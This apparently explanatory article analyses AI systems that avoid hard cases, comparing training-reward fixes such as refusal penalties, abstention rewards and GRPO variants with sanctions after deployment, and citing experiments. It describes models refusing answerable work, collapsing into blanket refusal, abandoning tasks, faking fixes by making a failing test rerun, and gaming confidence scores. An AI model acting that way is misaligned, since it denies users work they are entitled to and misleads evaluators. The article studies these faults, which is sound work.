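# AI systems that avoid hard cases: correcting the training reward or imposing sanctions after deployment

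## What hard-case avoidance is and where it can be corrected

Hard-case avoidance is a failing of artificial intelligence (AI) systems judged by results. Such a system can improve its record by getting better at its work or by avoiding tasks it is likely to get wrong. It avoids a hard case when it declines the task, passes it on, substitutes another task or puts in too little effort because doing so scores better, even though an attempt would have served the user. Surgeons, lawyers and schools face the same temptation when their success rates are published, and some of the thinking about remedies for AI draws on their experience.

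There are two competing kinds of remedy. A developer can change what the system learns by changing the score it trains on, for instance by subtracting points for refusals or awarding more points for difficult work. Once the system is in use, regulators, customers and courts can act through audits, damages, loss of a licence or loss of reputation. People who favour one or the other disagree mainly about whether sanctioning a company changes the model it sells, and whether pressure in training removes avoidance or only makes it harder to see.

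A case is hard for a particular system when the success probability *p*, the chance that the system succeeds if it tries, is low compared with the system's other tasks. Long multiplication can be hard for a small language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) but is trivial for a pocket calculator.

Declining is often the right thing to do. Justified abstention means declining a case because an attempt would probably do more harm than good to the user or to others. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) gives an artificially clear example, using multiple-choice questions from which the researchers had removed the correct option. The prompt offered four points for a right answer and zero for abstaining, and a wrong answer lost half a point, one point or two, depending on the version. Since every remaining option was wrong, abstaining earned the best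 available score. Most real cases are less clear, because an observer sees only that the system declined, and needs to know both *p* and how much harm a failure would do to tell whether it should have.

An AI system can also avoid a hard case without refusing it. Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to repair a test that fails about once in fifty runs, a fault that is notoriously slow to trace. The assistant can refuse outright, or it can hand the job back and recommend a senior engineer. It can ask a clarifying question that the files in front of it already answer, which leaves the next move to the programmer. Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, found this form of avoidance in its own agent. The assistant can also choose an easier task, such as tidying the code around the test, and report on that. Or it can put in thin effort by making the test rerun whenever it fails and declaring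 the fault repaired. Refusals are easy to count, but thin effort looks like an attempt, so a hurried evaluator may score it as a success.

### A worked example

An example system faces 100 cases, 70 easy and 30 hard. Its success probability is 0.9 on the easy cases and 0.4 on the hard ones. A success earns +1, a failure earns −1, and declining earns 0. Attempting an easy case therefore earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average, and attempting a hard case earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

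| Policy | Attempts | Successes | Failures | Score | Success rate on cases taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take every case | 100 | 75 | 25 | 50 | 75% |
| Decline the hard cases | 70 | 63 | 7 | 56 | 90% |

The system gains six points by declining the hard cases, but it loses the 12 successes it would have had on them. Its success rate rises from 75% to 90% even though its skill has not improved. Critics feared that public report cards on surgeons would have the same effect.

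Declining also prevented 18 failures, so we can't yet conclude from these numbers that the system wronged anybody. If a failure hurts the user as much as a success helps, the score matches the user's interests and the system was right to decline. Let a success be worth 1 to the user and a failure −*c*. An attempt at a hard case is then worth 0.4 − 0.6*c* on average, which is positive as long as *c* is below two-thirds. A programmer who can test a proposed repair and discard it within a minute might put *c* at 0.1, which would make the 30 hard attempts worth 10.2 in total. For a patient who takes the wrong drug, *c* is far above 1. The system declines and scores the same in both situations, but declining is hard-case avoidance for the programmer and justified abstention for the patient. A flat −1 for every failure therefore rewards avoidance wherever failures do little harm.

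Real systems also exchange successes for failures. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than the earlier Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. Whether users were better off depends on *c*, which such scores do not include.

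### How a reward reaches the model

The +1, −1 and 0 in the example are rewards, which are numbers that a training program assigns to what a model does. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, the program scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. The score can come from a second model that predicts what human raters would prefer, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer to a mathematics problem. Behaviour that earned more reward in training tends to appear more often afterwards, whether or not the model wants anything. This can include behaviour that the designers never intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

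Many developers now use a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model produces a whole group of attempts at the same task, and the program scores each of them. It then computes an "advantage" for attempt *i* from its reward $R_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each step and adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. An older method, PPO, needs a separate learned estimate of how well the model ought to do on a task. GRPO uses the group's own average instead, and for that reason, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often run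 it with far more attempts per task.

Because the algorithm compares only attempts at the same task, it doesn't penalize the model merely because a task is hard and most attempts fail. But it can reinforce avoidance when one of the sampled attempts is a refusal. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a hard case from the example: six succeed, nine fail and one is a refusal. The average reward is −0.19. Each success gets an advantage of +1.25, each failure −0.86, and the refusal +0.20. Because the refusal scores above the average, the algorithm makes refusing this kind of case more likely. On an easy case, where attempts average 0.8, a refusal scores 0, far below the average, so the algorithm makes refusing less likely. If the model can tell the two kinds of case apart, the same rule trains it to attempt the easy ones and refuse the hard ones.

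The successes still carry the largest advantage. If training lifts *p* above 0.5 on these cases before the model settles into refusing, attempting earns more on average than refusing, and training starts to favour it. The effect also depends on the scoring rule. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0. A refusal then earns the same as a failure and can never score above the group's average, so that rule favours guessing over declining.

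A developer who dislikes the behavior a reward has produced can change the reward values and train again. This control acts directly on the model's weights and covers thousands of attempts, many of them at tasks whose right answer the developer already knows. However, it is limited by what the scoring program can detect. If the program cannot distinguish a low-effort attempt from an honest failure, both receive the same reward.

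A regulator can fine a company, a court can award damages, and a customer can cancel a contract. These actions change the company's costs but do not enter the training algorithm as a number. The model's conduct changes only if the company responds by retraining the model, altering the software around it, or taking it off the market. Unlike the developer, the regulator can judge conduct after the harm is known, with the circumstances in view, without having to write a formula for it in advance.

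Developers can also change the software around the model, which leaves the weights alone. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a rule outside the model that takes the model's stated confidence and the known penalty for an error, calculates whether answering is worth the risk, and enforces that decision in place of the model's own. A company threatened with a fine could install such a rule without retraining the model, though the rule's decisions would be only as reliable as the stated confidence.

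### What models do when they may choose

The broadest evidence that models favor some tasks over others comes from Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), who repeatedly offered 20 language models from ten providers a choice between two tasks in *AI Revealed Preferences*. Earlier studies had mostly asked models what they would prefer, but here the model had to name its choice on the first line and then start that task.

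The researchers used three designs. The first offered a shorter and a longer version of the same job, with the longer always exactly twice the length. Half of the jobs were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically, writing Roman numerals) and half were creative (crossword clues, metaphors, joke expansions of acronyms), with lists of up to 160 items. The second used pairs of questions from the website Quora, plus some synthetic ones. The third used pairs of professional assignments from GDPval, a benchmark of realistic office work. In this design, the researchers cut each answer off at 300 tokens (word fragments) to save money, but did not tell the models this before they chose.

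At equal output length, the models picked the shorter version more often when the job was tedious than when it was creative. This gap was larger in models that scored higher on a public index of general capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always write out their reasoning before they answer. Among the nine that do not, it was 0.58 with a p-value of 0.10, which is weak evidence from so few models. In the first group, more capable models chose shorter tedious jobs and longer creative ones, while in the second, the change came mainly from tedious jobs. *Social Priors* (2026), which reuses the forced choice and adds the option to decline both tasks, describes tedium as the largest known preference in this field.

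The models showed a different aversion on the Quora questions. Wang and colleagues had them label each question on 15 features, one of which was the likelihood that an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. Questions rated high on that feature scored 310 points lower on the Elo scale, which is used in chess, than otherwise similar questions rated low. Given one of each, a model picks the question with the likely unwelcome answer about one time in seven. The labels are uncertain, since the 20 models agreed only moderately on which questions deserved the high rating.

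A task can be tedious or uncomfortable without being difficult. A capable model can convert a Fahrenheit temperature almost without fail, and it can easily answer an awkward question honestly. Difficulty was not among the 15 features, and the questions could hardly have tested it, because an automatic labeller rated fewer than 1% as high-effort in the pool from which the researchers drew the real ones. Tedium may still be linked to the probability of success in this study, since the tedious lists, unlike the creative jobs, have right answers. If a model gets each item right 99% of the time, its chance of a flawless list falls from 45% at 80 items to 20% at 160. A habit of choosing the job with less room for error would therefore look much like a dislike of tedium, and the study's design cannot separate the two. The study does show, more generally, that models steer away from some useful work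 when they have the choice.

The best measurement of how models respond to difficulty itself suggests that they prefer harder tasks. For its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety and testing report that accompanies the model), Anthropic had models choose between pairs of tasks from a set of 3,600 and had another model rate each task's difficulty from 0 to 10. Harder tasks were more popular, and this preference appeared to strengthen with capability and was strongest in Mythos Preview. This is evidence against the simple claim that models avoid anything demanding. But the difficulty ratings closely tracked novelty and complexity, and Anthropic interprets the result as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones. A task can score 9 on this scale and still have a high *p*. For example, inventing a language, one of Mythos Preview's favourite tasks, is complex but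 almost impossible to get wrong.

The same tests show that the model's choices can differ from the user's needs. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview which tasks were most helpful, the ranking correlated at only 0.48 with its ranking of what it preferred to do. In one case it chose an art project about animal senses over a low-cost water filter that it acknowledged was more useful. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) reports behavior closer to choosing an easier task. The researchers let five models set their own goals in a learning game from cognitive science. People explored and gradually mastered new goals, while most of the models either kept exploiting one solution or performed surprisingly badly. The researchers acknowledge that a laboratory game differs from paid work.

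One informal experiment focused on difficult problems. A single author posted it on a web forum, apparently in 2025 judging by the chatbots tested, and nobody has peer-reviewed it. The author gave chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, 20 very difficult mathematics puzzles, with one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. In one version, the chatbots could also skip a limited number of puzzles, usually ten, for zero points. Skipping could never beat an attempt, since even a wild guess might be right. The chatbots still skipped two or three puzzles, but they attempted all 20 when the author removed the option. A base version of Llama, which lacked the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, skipped none. The author concluded that this training had taught the other chatbots to avoid being wrong.

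The pattern is suggestive, but the controls are weak. The author reports more than 40 runs but no table of results, and tested only one base model, Llama. Base models follow instructions poorly, so Llama may have skipped nothing because it failed to act on the offer to skip. A ChatGPT persona called Monday also skipped nothing, even though it is an assistant with the later training. The chatbots may also have assumed a hidden penalty for errors, which the author considers but rejects with little support.

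More systematic studies find the opposite fault, that models answer when they should abstain. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, models seldom abstained even when the prompt announced heavy penalties for errors, and their scores collapsed. *I-CALM* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5 mini on factual questions. With one point for a right answer, one point off for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, about 42% of the answers it gave were wrong. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 left that share practically unchanged, although at those stakes only near-certainty justifies an answer. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 lowered it to 28.5%. These payoffs were only stated in a prompt, and no weights changed. The results suggest that a model's readiness to decline depends more on habits learned in training than on the stakes described in the prompt, which would also explain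 why some chatbots skip a few puzzles when they gain nothing by skipping.

The closest evidence of hard-case avoidance comes from reports of daily use. Several users inside Anthropic described instances of Mythos Preview that gave up on a task, called it too difficult, said they did not want to continue, and kept refusing through several further exchanges. Anthropic's automatic monitoring for signs of distress in the model's output had missed these episodes. Anthropic thinks they may be more than isolated incidents, but it does not say how many there were or estimate how many of the abandoned tasks the model could have finished.

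## Correcting the reward with refusal penalties and abstention rewards

The strongest argument for acting in training is that the developer decides how many points the system gets for declining a case. In the worked example, the system gained six points by refusing the 30 hard cases, and a refusal penalty (points subtracted for declining) can cancel that gain. The penalty applies to every training case, including those no customer would have complained about, and it takes effect before anyone has relied on the system. The developer may need to change only one number in the scoring program to add it, while a court needs an injured user, evidence and a defendant before it can impose a sanction.

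The size of the penalty for declining answerable questions can greatly affect how often a model declines them. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small model to indicate when a question had no answer. With no penalty, the model declined 36.2% of answerable questions. A one-point penalty reduced this to 20.4%.

### The threshold for attempting a case

Suppose training pays $r_c$ for a correct answer, $r_w$ for a wrong one and $r_a$ for declining. A system with success probability *p* earns $p\,r_c + (1-p)\,r_w$ on average when it makes an attempt. Attempting pays better than declining when this exceeds $r_a$, which gives

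$$p > \frac{r_a - r_w}{r_c - r_w}$$

With payoffs of +1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 for refusal, the threshold is (0 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5, just above the 0.4 chance of success on the hard cases in the example. A refusal penalty of 0.2 lowers the threshold to 0.4, so attempting and refusing those cases have the same expected reward. A penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 0.25, which makes them all worth attempting. A larger reward for success on hard cases would also lower the threshold.

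When a system should abstain depends only on where the abstention reward lies between the payoffs for a right and a wrong answer. Adding the same amount to all three payoffs, or doubling them, doesn't change that relative position. A refusal penalty and a low abstention reward are therefore the same control on different scales. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, credit the rule to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970 for recognition systems that may reject an unclear input.

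A model can also abstain partway through an answer. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) estimate the model's chance of reaching a correct answer after each word fragment, and stop it when that chance falls below the abstention reward. They prove that, with perfect estimates, this rule earns at least as much reward as always finishing. But a model can earn more reward while solving fewer problems. Without the rule, the model Phi-3 correctly answered 16% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems. When the rule stopped it on 90% of the problems, it correctly answered 64% of the rest, so it solved about 6 problems per 100 instead of 16.

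An attempt helps the user on average when the probability of success, *p*, exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the harm from a failure when a success is worth 1. For the programmer in the earlier example, *c* is 0.1, so the threshold is about 0.09, and matching it on the +1/−1 scale takes a refusal penalty of about 0.82. For a patient with *c* at 9, the threshold is 0.9, which takes an abstention reward of 0.8. A developer who trains one model for both users with one fixed penalty or reward for declining will get the threshold wrong for at least one of them. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method that avoids this by having the user state a risk level *t* between 0 and 1 and giving the model a reward of 2*t* − 1 for declining, which makes the threshold exactly *t*.

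### The cost in wrong answers

A refusal penalty makes the system also attempt the cases between the old threshold and the new one. If the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the system fails one to three times for each success on these cases. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on medical entrance exam questions, each with four options and an added "I don't know". They trained two small models, Qwen-3-4B and Granite-3.3-2B, with +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and four different abstention rewards.

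| Abstention reward | Threshold | Qwen: correct / wrong / declined (%) | Granite: correct / wrong / declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

At a penalty of 0.5, the threshold equals the chance of a blind guess being right among four options, so no question is worth declining, and neither model declined any. Raising the penalty from zero to 0.5 gave Qwen 4.9 more right answers and 12.3 more wrong ones per 100 questions, or about five extra wrong answers for every two extra right ones. That might be acceptable to a student revising for the exam, but not to a doctor looking up a dose. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the trend is more reliable than any single entry.

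The rule also depends on the model sometimes declining during training. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite answered "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training. After training with a penalty of 0.25, it declined nothing, although it still got a third of the problems wrong. Jha and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration, since the algorithm had hardly any refusals to compare with the attempts.

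### What the penalty did in Abstain-R1

Liang and colleagues started from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. About 70% of the questions in the reinforcement learning stage had an answer. The rest left out necessary information, such as a request for the value of *x*² + *y* that never defines *y*. On an answerable question, the model earned 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and in the main version it lost 1 for "I don't know". On an unanswerable question, it earned 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it also identified what was missing.

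Since declining an answerable question never beats guessing under these payoffs, a model that knew it had one would always attempt it. But the model has to work out for itself which kind of question it faces. Let *u* be the chance that the question is unanswerable and *k* the refusal penalty, and assume that the model can identify what is missing. An attempt then earns (1 − *u*)*p* on average, and declining earns *u* − (1 − *u*)*k*. Declining pays better when

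$$u > \frac{p + k}{1 + p + k}$$

With no penalty, a question that the model would solve half the time is worth declining once *u* passes 33%. For a hard question with *p* at 0.1, the threshold is only 9%. The reward therefore encourages the model to avoid hard cases, even though nobody intended it, because the model needs less doubt to favor refusing when it expects less reward from an attempt. A penalty of 1 raises the two thresholds to 60% and 52%, which narrows the gap between ordinary and hard questions from 24 percentage points to 8.

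The researchers trained the model with penalties of 0, 0.5 and 1 and tested it on questions from several fields, including mathematics and medicine.

| Version | Answerable: correct (%) | Answerable: declined (%) | Unanswerable: declined (%) | Unanswerable: declined, with the right explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| No penalty | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
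| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 | 50.4 |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

The first half point of penalty caused most of the change. It raised accuracy on answerable questions by 11 points and cut false refusals by more than a third. It also lowered correct refusals from 82.4% to 63.9%, so the model attempted over a third of the questions that had no answer. Doubling the penalty slightly improved all four figures. A stronger penalty should not have increased correct refusals, so that increase may be chance variation between training runs.

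Even with the larger penalty, the model declined a fifth of the answerable questions, slightly more than before training. Some of those refusals may have been sensible, since "answerable" means only that an answer exists, and a 3-billion-weight model may have been unable to find it. Another version, trained without any unanswerable questions, declined 0.5% of the answerable ones and got 67.5% right. Per 100 answerable questions, it attempted about 20 more than the main version and answered about 10 more correctly. This suggests that the main version could have solved roughly half of the answerable questions it declined, although the two models were trained differently.

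### How a small reward produces blanket refusal

Granite's results in the earlier table do not fit the threshold rule. With an abstention reward of 0, the model should have kept answering the questions it was more likely than not to get right, yet it declined 78% of all questions. At 0.3 it declined everything. The rule gives the best policy for a given reward, but training does not always reach that policy.

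*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a method called abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL), reports the most extreme example. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a search agent, a model that can query Wikipedia repeatedly before it answers. The questions came from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, three "multi-hop" sets that require combining several facts. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. With these rewards, the threshold for abstaining equals the abstention reward, so a fixed abstention reward of 0.05 should lead the model to decline only questions it would get right less than one time in 20. But when training began from the ordinary model, it learned to refuse 99.9% of questions and got none right. With an abstention reward of zero, the same model got 49.3% right.

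Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, describe a mechanism that probably explains this. GRPO, the algorithm in both studies, divides each advantage by the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose 14 of 16 attempts at a question are wrong and two are refusals worth 0.05 each. The refusals get an advantage of +2.65, the same as if the abstention reward were 1, because the division cancels out the size of the reward. One correct answer in the group would raise the average above 0.05 and make the refusals' advantage negative, but a model that has not yet learned to search may rarely produce one.

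Using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions, Gao and colleagues found that early in training, most groups that mixed refusals with other responses had no correct answer. With rewards of +1, −1 and 0 and the smallest batch of questions per training step, the model soon refused every question. All attempts at a question then earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and learning stops. Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap.

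Zhang and colleagues' other runs support the explanation. In these, the model was trained on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model before reinforcement learning began. It could already find some answers by then, and its refusal rate was only 23.9% even with a fixed abstention reward of 0.2.

#### Hard questions can silence easy ones

Che and colleagues found a second route to collapse, which is more worrying for users because it affects questions the model can answer. They consider rewards of +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If answering everything loses points on average, training makes the model less likely to answer in general. Whether the model answers depends partly on internal mechanisms that all questions share, so training on hard questions also makes it less likely to answer easy ones.

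Once the model has almost stopped answering, easy questions do little to raise its answer rate. Let *a* be the probability that the model answers. In Che and colleagues' simplified model, training's push on the decision to answer is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. The researchers prove that the pull from the penalty for drifting from the original model contains the same factor, so it fades too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering, so a developer who watched only the average reward would think that training was going well.

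They tested the prediction on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, using a training mixture in which answering every question would lose points. On 500 separate questions that the model answered well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they repeated the training without the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions, the median stayed at 1.000, so the hard questions had caused the refusals. A 7-billion-weight model, trained in a single run, also stopped answering within ten steps, kept refusing for about 6,000 more, and then partly recovered. In all these tests, the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first word fragment, which makes the choice more abrupt than in ordinary use.

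The condition matches the results of Jha and colleagues. Before training, and without the option to decline, Granite answered 46.8% of the medical questions correctly. Answering every question would have given it an average reward of −0.06, less than the 0 it received for declining, and it collapsed. With a penalty of 0.25 for declining, answering everything gave a higher reward than refusing everything, and Granite declined 7% of the questions. Qwen started at 67.5% correct, so answering everything would have given it an average reward of 0.35, more than even the highest abstention reward of 0.3, and it did not collapse. Results from two small models are not conclusive, but a developer can make this comparison before training begins.

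### Matching the reward to the question

AWA-RL replaces the fixed abstention reward with one that depends on the question. Before training the model to abstain, Zhang and colleagues estimate *p* for each question from a version of the model that never declines, and treat anything below 0.05 as 0.05. The abstention reward is then

$$r_a = 1 - p^{\gamma} - P$$

where γ, which they call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1, and *P* is an adjustment they recalculate during training from how often the model has been refusing.

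Ignoring *P*, a correct answer scores 1, so an attempt scores *p* on average, and attempting is better than declining when *p* + *p*^γ > 1. The threshold for *p* is 0.5 at γ = 1, 0.38 at γ = 0.5, about 0.245 at γ = 0.2 and 0.19 at γ = 0.125. For a hard case with *p* = 0.4, attempting scores 0.4 on average, while declining scores 0.6 at γ = 1 but only 0.17 at γ = 0.2. Lowering the courage factor γ therefore has the same effect on the threshold as a refusal penalty, and γ = 0.2 corresponds to a penalty of about 0.51 on the +1/−1 scale.

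Zhang and colleagues instead treat *p*^γ as the expected reward of an attempt and compare it with 1 − *p*^γ, which would put the threshold at about 0.03 for γ = 0.2. But an attempt is correct with probability *p*, not *p*^γ, so their own payoffs imply the higher threshold.

The adjustment *P* compares the share of refusals in each batch with an expected share, which is 1 minus the average of *p*^γ. If the model refuses too often, the abstention reward falls, approaching −1 as refusals approach 100%. The reward for refusing is then lower than for a wrong answer, which guards against collapse. If the model refuses too rarely, the abstention reward rises towards 1. The courage factor γ also sets the expected share. For the example system with 70 easy and 30 hard cases, the expected number of refusals is 25 at γ = 1 and between six and seven at γ = 0.2.

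The table gives averages over the three question sets. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly, and precision is the share of its answers that were correct. "Prepared" means that the model was first trained on the 5,000 successful searches.

| Starting model | Abstention reward | Accuracy | Refused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.493 | 0.017 | 0.500 |
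| Ordinary | Fixed, 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary | Adjusted, γ = 1 | 0.322 | 0.360 | 0.475 |
| Ordinary | Adjusted, γ = 0.2 | 0.459 | 0.246 | 0.591 |
| Prepared | None | 0.552 | 0.012 | 0.559 |
| Prepared | Fixed, 0.2 | 0.488 | 0.239 | 0.649 |
| Prepared | Fixed, 0.6 | 0.438 | 0.421 | 0.750 |
| Prepared | Adjusted, γ = 1 | 0.458 | 0.383 | 0.738 |
| Prepared | Adjusted, γ = 0.2 | 0.529 | 0.192 | 0.662 |
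| Prepared | Adjusted, γ = 0.125 | 0.545 | 0.125 | 0.628 |

For the prepared model, the adjusted reward at γ = 0.2 raised precision from 0.559 to 0.662 while accuracy fell from 0.552 to 0.529. Per 100 questions, the model gave about 16 fewer wrong answers and two fewer right ones. With the fixed reward of 0.2, the drop in wrong answers was about the same, but the model gave six fewer right ones. The adjusted reward also avoided collapse in the ordinary model, where even a fixed reward of 0.05 had caused it.

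The results differed across the three sets. On MuSiQue, the hardest, the prepared model's accuracy barely changed (0.392 to 0.395) and it refused 13.7% of questions. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose slightly. The whole drop in average accuracy came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where accuracy fell from 0.591 to 0.508 and the model refused 34.1% of questions. The model therefore refused most often on a set where it would have been right more than half the time, and much less on the set where it usually failed, so something other than *p* must be influencing its refusals. A developer who looked only at the averages would miss the loss of about eight correct answers per 100 questions on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

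Zhang and colleagues also tried changing the training questions instead of the reward. When 30% of the questions had no answer, training that started from the ordinary model led to too many refusals (52.2% of the test questions), while training that started from the prepared model led to too few (1.8%).

#### TIAR changes the margin, not the threshold

TIAR, a method from Pan and colleagues, also varies the abstention reward with difficulty. It builds on TruthRL, a 2025 method that gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, which they show sets a threshold of 0.5 for every question. They argue that a fixed reward treats all questions as equally difficult, and propose a reward of 1 − 2*p* for declining, where *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly, estimated from its current group of attempts. An attempt earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so declining is still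 better only when *p* is below 0.5. The new reward leaves the threshold unchanged but widens the margin. At *p* = 0.4, declining beats attempting by 0.4 points instead of 0.2. With γ = 1, AWA-RL's basic formula is the same reward on a scale from 0 to 1. AWA-RL's courage factor moves its threshold, and TIAR has no equivalent.

A wider margin could still help a model learn the same threshold faster. But when Pan and colleagues put the new reward directly into GRPO, it also shifted the average and spread of the group's rewards, which weakened the signal from correct answers to hard questions. Average accuracy fell by 0.76 points. So they kept the original rewards and then added 1 − 2*p* to the advantage of each refusal, which keeps the threshold at 0.5.

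The gains were small. The Llama version of TIAR beat the fixed reward on 17 of 31 question sets on a measure that combines the share of its refusals that were warranted with the share of warranted refusals it made. It was more accurate on 11 of 24 sets. Each result comes from one training run with 656 questions. With the adjustment at 0.3 of its full strength, the model did worse than with either the full adjustment or no adjustment, which suggests that differences between runs may be as large as the effect.

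#### Penalizing refusal only where the model has succeeded

KARL, the remedy that Gao and colleagues propose, sets the reward for refusing based on each group of attempts. A refusal receives the same penalty as a wrong answer if any attempt in the group is correct, and a reward of +1 if none is. To keep the model out of the abstention trap, the first stage of training applies this rule to half of the questions and rewards only correct answers on the other half. The second stage applies the rule to all questions.

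On the questions the researchers trained for, Llama got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong under KARL, against 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong under fixed rewards of +1, −1 and 0. KARL thus recovers only some of the correct answers that the fixed reward suppressed, and it also produces more errors. A model rewarded only for correct answers got 56.3% right, but it never declined and got the other 43.7% wrong. When Gao and colleagues used that simpler reward for the entire first stage, the model lost the ability to abstain and did not regain it in the second, because it no longer produced any refusals to reward.

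### Training confidence and deciding later

Che and colleagues conclude that developers should take refusal out of training. In their scheme, the model answers every question and reports its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. It earns points for correct answers and for accurate confidence reports. A separate rule, applied only after deployment, withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold. Because the model must answer every question in training, it cannot learn to refuse. Customers can set the threshold according to how much harm a failure would do.

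The reward for accuracy is the Brier score, 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the model's reported confidence. Used alone, this score would create a new kind of hard-case avoidance. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, but it scores 1 if it deliberately answers wrongly and reports 0. Che and colleagues show that a bonus of more than one point for each correct answer removes this incentive, whatever the model's chance of being right. With their bonus of 2, the honest attempt scores 1.39 on average, and the deliberately wrong answer still scores 1.

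In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions that passed the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, 98% of questions passed by the end and accuracy reached 94%. The researchers used a simple statistical tool to read confidence from the model's internal state, so they have not shown that the confidence a model states in words would work as well.

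### Unequal refusals and missing answer keys

Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward tied to *p* may lead a model to refuse questions about some groups of people more than others. Language models tend to do worse on minority cultures, underrepresented groups and languages with little written material. Suppose a model correctly answers 40% of questions about one country and 20% of questions about a less documented one. At γ = 0.2, declining earns 0.17 for the first country and 0.28 for the second, so training favours attempts for the first and refusals for the second. Each time the model refuses, it also loses a chance to learn from an attempt. A fixed threshold between 20% and 40% would also favour attempts for one country and refusals for the other, but the adjusted reward widens the margin.

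None of the models trained in these experiments has more than about 8 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to the much larger systems that companies sell. Larger models may answer more questions correctly before this training and so be less prone to the abstention trap, but none of these studies tests that. The tasks also suit the method unusually well, because nearly all are questions with a known right answer and a refusal is usually a fixed phrase such as "I don't know" or "not enough information". Pan and colleagues acknowledge that in real conversations a model may instead ask for clarification or give part of an answer.

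A refusal penalty is hard to apply when an assistant is asked to repair a test that fails once in fifty runs. There may be no answer key for checking the repair, and the scoring program would have to recognize an unnecessary question or an easier substitute task as a refusal before it could subtract the penalty. Without an estimate of *p*, the developer also could not tell whether the extra attempts were producing good repairs or bad ones.

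## Paying more for hard cases: difficulty weights and risk-equalizing payments

A refusal penalty lowers the reward for declining a case. A developer can instead reward hard cases more, using either of two tools that are easy to confuse. A difficulty weight multiplies how strongly a model learns from its results on the hard cases the developer gives it. A risk-equalizing payment subtracts the expected result for a case of that difficulty from the actual result, which changes how much a system gains by taking the case rather than declining it.

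A difficulty weight alone does not make a system more willing to take hard cases. In the earlier example, 16 attempts at a hard case produced six successes, nine failures and one refusal, and the refusal received an advantage of +0.20. Doubling the case's weight doubles every advantage in the group, so training reinforces the refusal twice as strongly. Multiplying the payoffs fails in the same way. If a success on a hard case earned +3 and a failure −3, an attempt would lose 0.6 points on average instead of 0.2, and declining would still earn 0.

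However, extra weight can speed up learning, and once a system's success probability *p* on the hard cases rises above 0.5, it no longer gains by declining them.

### Why a model learns little from very hard cases

Under GRPO, a model learns most from tasks it gets right about half the time. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that a share *p* of the attempts in a group is right. The formula for the advantage then gives

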